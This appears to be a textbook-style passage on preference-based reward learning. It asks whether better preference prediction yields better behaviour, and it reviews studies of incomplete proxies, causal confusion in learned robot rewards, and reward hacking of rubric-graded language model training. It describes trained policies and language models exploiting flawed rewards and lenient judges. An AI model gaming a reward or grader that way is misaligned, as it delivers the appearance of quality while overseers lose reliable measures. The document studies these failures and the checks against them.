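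The highest AUC for a reward model was 0.833, on Reddit, which probably also has the least noisy labels. Its labels come from the votes of many readers instead of one annotator. Movva and colleagues also kept only pairs in which the preferred comment had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the other. This filter removes pairs with similar vote counts, where votes are least reliable, so the higher AUC isn't evidence that Reddit's readers have simpler tastes.

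The simulated users in Barreto and colleagues' study never contradict themselves, so a perfect model would be right every time. After 90 answers from each new user, the model with 32 learned features was still wrong 21 per cent of the time, and accuracy was rising by less than one percentage point for every 20 further answers. Because the users are consistent, the errors must come from the model. Either the learned features miss part of what the users care about, or 90 answers are still too few to fit the weights. A researcher who saw the same curve for real people might well blame their inconsistency.

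## Whether better prediction gives better behaviour

Held-out accuracy weights every pair of options equally, but a planner's behaviour depends almost entirely on which options the reward model ranks highest.

Suppose a person has a fixed ranking of 1,000 trajectories, which form 499,500 pairs. One reward model gets the whole ranking right, except that it puts the worst trajectory first. It misjudges only the 999 pairs that contain this trajectory, so its accuracy is 99.8 per cent, but the planner picks the worst trajectory. Another model ranks the best 500 trajectories correctly and puts the other 500 below them in random order. Its accuracy is about 87.5 per cent, and the planner picks the best trajectory. A learned feature that corrected the second model would add about 12.5 points of accuracy without changing the planner's choice, while one that corrected the first would add only 0.2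 points but switch the planner from the worst trajectory to the best.

Real models rarely fail in such a clear-cut way, but driving has examples of both kinds. Very few pairs may differ in hard braking, as with the omitted feature in the earlier example on pair frequency, yet a planner with no penalty for it may brake hard in every queue. A feature that determines whether a crash is worse than leaving the road can raise accuracy on random pairs, but a planner with any sensible weights avoids both even without that feature.

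### When the reward leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, optimising an incomplete reward eventually does harm. In its model, the world has $L$ attributes, and a person's utility $U$ rises with each of them. Because resources are limited, a state $s$ is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises with each attribute. At the limit, more of one attribute therefore means less of another. A robot receives a proxy reward that depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes and rises with each of those. It changes the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

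If this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy rewards, so the state would not be the best one under the proxy.

In their example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. The starting point and path below are invented, and no attribute goes below zero.

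| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation helps at first, because revenue and engagement start low and are easy to raise. By the last row, the proxy has risen sevenfold, but the designers are worse off than when they started.

The loss is modest here because the attributes stop at zero. The main theorem covers cases where an omitted attribute can fall much further. Utility then ends below any level one cares to name, provided that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. One way to meet this condition is for each attribute's sensitivity,

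$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i},$$

to fall towards zero as the attribute grows. (The proof also needs $U$ and $C$ to be sums of separate terms, one per attribute, and the slope of $C$ to stay above some positive number.) Sensitivity is the utility gained per unit of resources, so the condition describes diminishing returns.

For a car with four hand-designed features, the harm from omitting an attribute depends on whether it trades off against the listed features. A planner that ignores smoothness will sacrifice it if gaining speed always makes the ride less smooth, but the omission does no harm if smoothness improves along with the listed features. Most losses in driving are also bounded, since a car can only brake as hard as its brakes allow. The theorem is therefore a reason to look for harm, but it doesn't estimate its size. The theorem also applies however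 often the omitted attribute differs in the comparisons, whereas prediction accuracy depends heavily on how often it differs.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The first is for the robot to keep all the omitted attributes at their starting values, so that it can safely optimise the person's utility over the others, but they admit that a large and unknown set of attributes is hard to protect. The second is for the person to replace the proxy as the world changes. If the robot wastes no resources, a proxy built from the attributes with the highest current sensitivity guarantees an improvement over a small enough step. In the table, revenue and engagement have the highest sensitivity until all four attributes reach 5, which is when the person should change the proxy. One way to do this could be to learn a new feature from comparisons of the car's latest behaviour, though this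 relies on the network finding the right one.

### When a learned feature tracks the wrong thing

If two properties of a trajectory are correlated in the comparisons, a network can predict preferences equally well from either one. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when a robot then optimises the learned reward.

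Tien and colleagues used simulated people whose true reward they knew. An expert robot produced the trajectories, with anywhere from none to all of its actions replaced by random ones. The researchers took every pair from sets of 40, 120 and 324 trajectories, which gave 780, 7,140 and 52,326 comparisons, and fitted a neural network to each set. The test set contained 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories. They then trained a policy, the rule by which the robot acts, to maximise the learned reward by trial and error. In three of the tasks, a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. Each cell below gives the accuracy on the test pairs, followed by the policy's success rate.

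| Task | 780 comparisons | 7,140 comparisons | 52,326 comparisons | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 93.9%, 4% | 96.2%, 5% | 96.6%, 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 89.1%, 6% | 96.0%, 44% | 97.6%, 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 86.9%, 0% | 91.8%, 0.3% | 92.8%, 1% | 97% |

Adding more comparisons closed over half of the gap in the feeding task but almost none of it in the other two. In the reaching task, using the largest dataset lowered the policy's average true reward from −11.9 to −42.7, although accuracy rose by 0.4 points. With the largest dataset, the learned rewards gave these poor policies higher scores than the successful ones, so the trial-and-error training did not cause the poor results.

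The three datasets differ less than their sizes suggest. The largest has 67 times as many comparisons as the smallest but only eight times as many trajectories, all from the same expert and its random variations. Extra comparisons of this kind rarely give the network new information. The test trajectories came from the same source, so the test couldn't reveal errors on behaviour that this source never produced.

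The reaching task shows how such an error arises. The true reward depended on only five of the network's 13 inputs, and the irrelevant ones included the arm's angles and joint speeds. In the comparisons, faster joint movement was weakly correlated with higher reward, so the network learned a slight bonus for speed. The bonus did little harm at ordinary speeds, but the trained policy ignored the target and spun the arm very fast. Removing the irrelevant inputs made the policy much better and raised accuracy a little.

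Better prediction didn't improve behaviour in the feeding task, where the network misused a relevant input. In most of the trajectories, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so its signed position was nearly the same as its distance from the mouth. The network rewarded the signed position, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. A hand-designed feature that measured absolute distance would have ruled this out.

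In the scratching task, Tien and colleagues added a feature that records whether the robot has just made a proper scratching movement. Performance improved drastically, although the network could already work this out from its inputs. In the Moral Machine data, a feature computed from existing inputs stopped improving predictions once the dataset was large enough, but such a feature can evidently still matter a great deal for optimisation.

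Leaving out a relevant input also did serious damage. In a further feeding experiment, the policy succeeded 97 per cent of the time when the reward network could use information about the food, and 4 per cent of the time when it couldn't. Without that information, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. (The 97 per cent is well above the 60 per cent in the table, so the two experiments probably differed in other ways, such as the size of the network.)

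Tien and colleagues tried two repairs, and both failed. In one, they penalised the policy for straying from the trajectories in the comparisons, but the policy exploited the penalty too and performed even worse. In the other, they collected new comparisons from the policy's own behaviour over 50 rounds of retraining. The learned reward still predicted preferences accurately, but the policy continued to perform poorly. They call this second test preliminary, but it suggests that new comparisons alone may not correct a learned reward.

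Learned rewards don't always go wrong this way. In a simulated running task, the true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the inputs. The learned reward was roughly in line with the true one with the two larger datasets.

In all these experiments the network supplied the entire reward. The mixed model of Katz and colleagues is less vulnerable because its learned feature is bounded, so a planner can't get unlimited reward from it by driving to some extreme. The feature can still cause an accident if its weight is large enough to override the collision feature.

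### Named features scored by a language model

A list of named features limits what a reward model can learn. In *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) chose 13 features for chatbot answers, including factual accuracy, readability, sufficient detail and general helpfulness. A language model scored each answer from 1 to 10 on every feature. A logistic regression with 14 weights then combined these scores and the answer's length into a reward. They compared this with a standard reward model, which they made by fine-tuning Flan-T5-XL, a language model with three billion parameters, on the same preference data.

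Go and colleagues give no held-out accuracy for either kind of reward model, so their study can't show which one predicts people's choices better. They tested the answers each model selects. A small language model wrote 16 answers to a prompt, and the reward model picked the one with the highest score. Another language model, Claude 2, compared this answer with a random one from the same 16.

Go and colleagues also tested for over-optimisation, which means pursuing a fitted reward so hard that true quality levels off or falls. They used an existing reward model in place of human judges and fitted new models to its choices. They then used the new models to pick the best of up to 256 answers, and checked whether the original model's score rose too. The last two columns give the rank correlation between the two scores as the number of answers grew. A value of 1 means they always rose together.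 SHP is a dataset of replies to questions posted online.

| Reward model | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, SHP | Correlation, HH-RLHF | Correlation, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named features, scored by GPT-3.5 | 81% | 67% | 0.997 | 0.981 |
| Named features, scored by Flan-T5-XL | 74% | 58% | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| Standard model | 59% | 56% | 0.665 | 0.057 |

The two rows that use Flan-T5-XL are the fairest comparison. Selecting with the named features gave clearly better answers on HH-RLHF, while the difference on SHP is within the margin of error. The named features also held up far better under hard selection on both datasets. The GPT-3.5 correlations come from a much milder test, with at most 16 answers to choose from.

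It is less clear that the advantage comes from the list of features. The helpfulness score alone won 71 per cent of the time on HH-RLHF, compared with 74 per cent for all 14 features, with standard errors of about three points. Asking a language model how helpful an answer is comes close to asking for the overall preference, so the advantage may come mostly from what the model had learned before it saw any comparisons. All the models are also old by now, and the study used the reward only to select among finished answers. It did not train a model to maximise the reward, which applies much more optimisation pressure.

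### Rubrics under stronger optimisation

Recent work applies that pressure to rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, such as whether an answer mentions a drug's side effects. A language model judges which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways this can fail: the judge may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may lack a criterion that matters. They trained a language model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong judge. To detect false credits, they took the criteria that the judge had newly credited since the last checkpoint and measured the share that all three models on a separate panel rejected. On medical questions, this share rose during training from 39 to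 65 per cent with the weak judge, but stayed between 15 and 21 per cent with the strong one.

The strong judge did not make up for criteria missing from the rubric. When the three models on the panel were given the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of medical prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 per cent. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

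The weighting of the rubrics may explain this. In the collections that Mahmoud and colleagues examined, criteria for things an answer should contain held 90.2 per cent of the weight, and criteria for correctness or for things to avoid held 8.6 per cent. During training, the model met more of the first kind and slightly fewer of the second. This matches what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell predict when omitted qualities compete with rewarded ones. The evidence is correlational, though, because Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether rebalancing the rubrics would remove the damage. They also trained each configuration only once and used language models rather than people to judge the answers.

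Even when a weighted sum includes every important criterion, an answer can still miss a critical one and recover the lost reward on easier ones, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains. For example, a medical answer that gives the wrong dose could regain the reward with a clear layout and several standard warnings.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by ignoring a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each training step. They tracked training with two judges, the one that supplied the reward and a stronger one. The stronger judge's score on science questions fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout, and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The reward on the training questions was about 95 per cent in both cases, so it didn't reflect this difference. Dropout also can't add missing criteria, and the stronger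 judge would overlook the same omissions because it marks answers against a rubric too. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes to repair defects in the rubrics before training starts.

### How well accuracy forecasts the result

Several studies have compared the accuracy of many reward models with the quality of the language models trained with them. How closely the two are related depends on which preference comparisons are used to measure accuracy. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes training runs with 17 reward models. Accuracy on the M-RewardBench benchmark explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in the results, while accuracy on CARE explained more than 60 per cent.

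*R-Align* (2026) examines reward models that write out a reason for each verdict. On one benchmark, their accuracy had a correlation of only 0.37 with the performance of the language models trained with them. A stricter score, which also checks the reasons, had a correlation of 0.95. All the accuracies lay between 73 and 76 per cent, and even a useful measure can correlate weakly over such a narrow range. But a developer deciding whether to add a learned feature is often looking at a difference of that size.

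The effect of better prediction also depends on how the reward is used. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy on its benchmark was a good guide to performance when a reward model only had to pick the best of several answers, but was less reliable for training. Training results could be much worse if the reward model and the language model being trained came from different model families, whatever the reward model's accuracy.

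### Measurements to make before adding a learned feature

The most direct test is to optimise both rewards and let the person compare the resulting behaviour. In the driving study, Katz and colleagues could have planned a trajectory with each model in 20 new traffic scenes and shown each user both versions in random order. If the learned feature made no difference, a user would have only about a 2 per cent chance of picking the mixed model's version in 15 or more scenes. Users should judge the ride as a whole, because a checklist of the known features would miss anything not on the list.

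Engineers can run some easier checks before anyone watches a trajectory, such as comparing the optimised trajectories with those that users judged. If an optimised trajectory involves a speed or an angle that no user judged, held-out accuracy is no evidence that the reward is right for that speed or angle. Tien and colleagues showed why this matters by measuring the distance between learned and true rewards. On the original trajectories, a reward learned from noisy answers was closer to the true reward than one learned from perfect answers, but it was further away on the trajectories that the trained policies produced.

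It also helps to train the mixed model twice, on separate halves of the answers, and use one copy to score the trajectories that the other selects. Go and colleagues did this with their reward models. A large drop in the score means the planner is exploiting chance patterns in the data, but both copies may have learned the same misleading correlation, so a small drop is only mildly reassuring.

An engineer can also vary the strength of the optimisation by taking the trajectory with the highest fitted reward from sets of 4, 16, 64 and 256 candidates and asking people to rate the winners. If the ratings peak at 16 while the fitted reward keeps rising, the feature may be safe for choosing among a few sensible plans but not for an open-ended search.

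Finally, the engineer should check whether a hand-written feature, such as a sharper heading feature for user 1, improves the ride as much as the network does. If so, the hand-written feature is safer, because it gives the planner fewer inputs to exploit.
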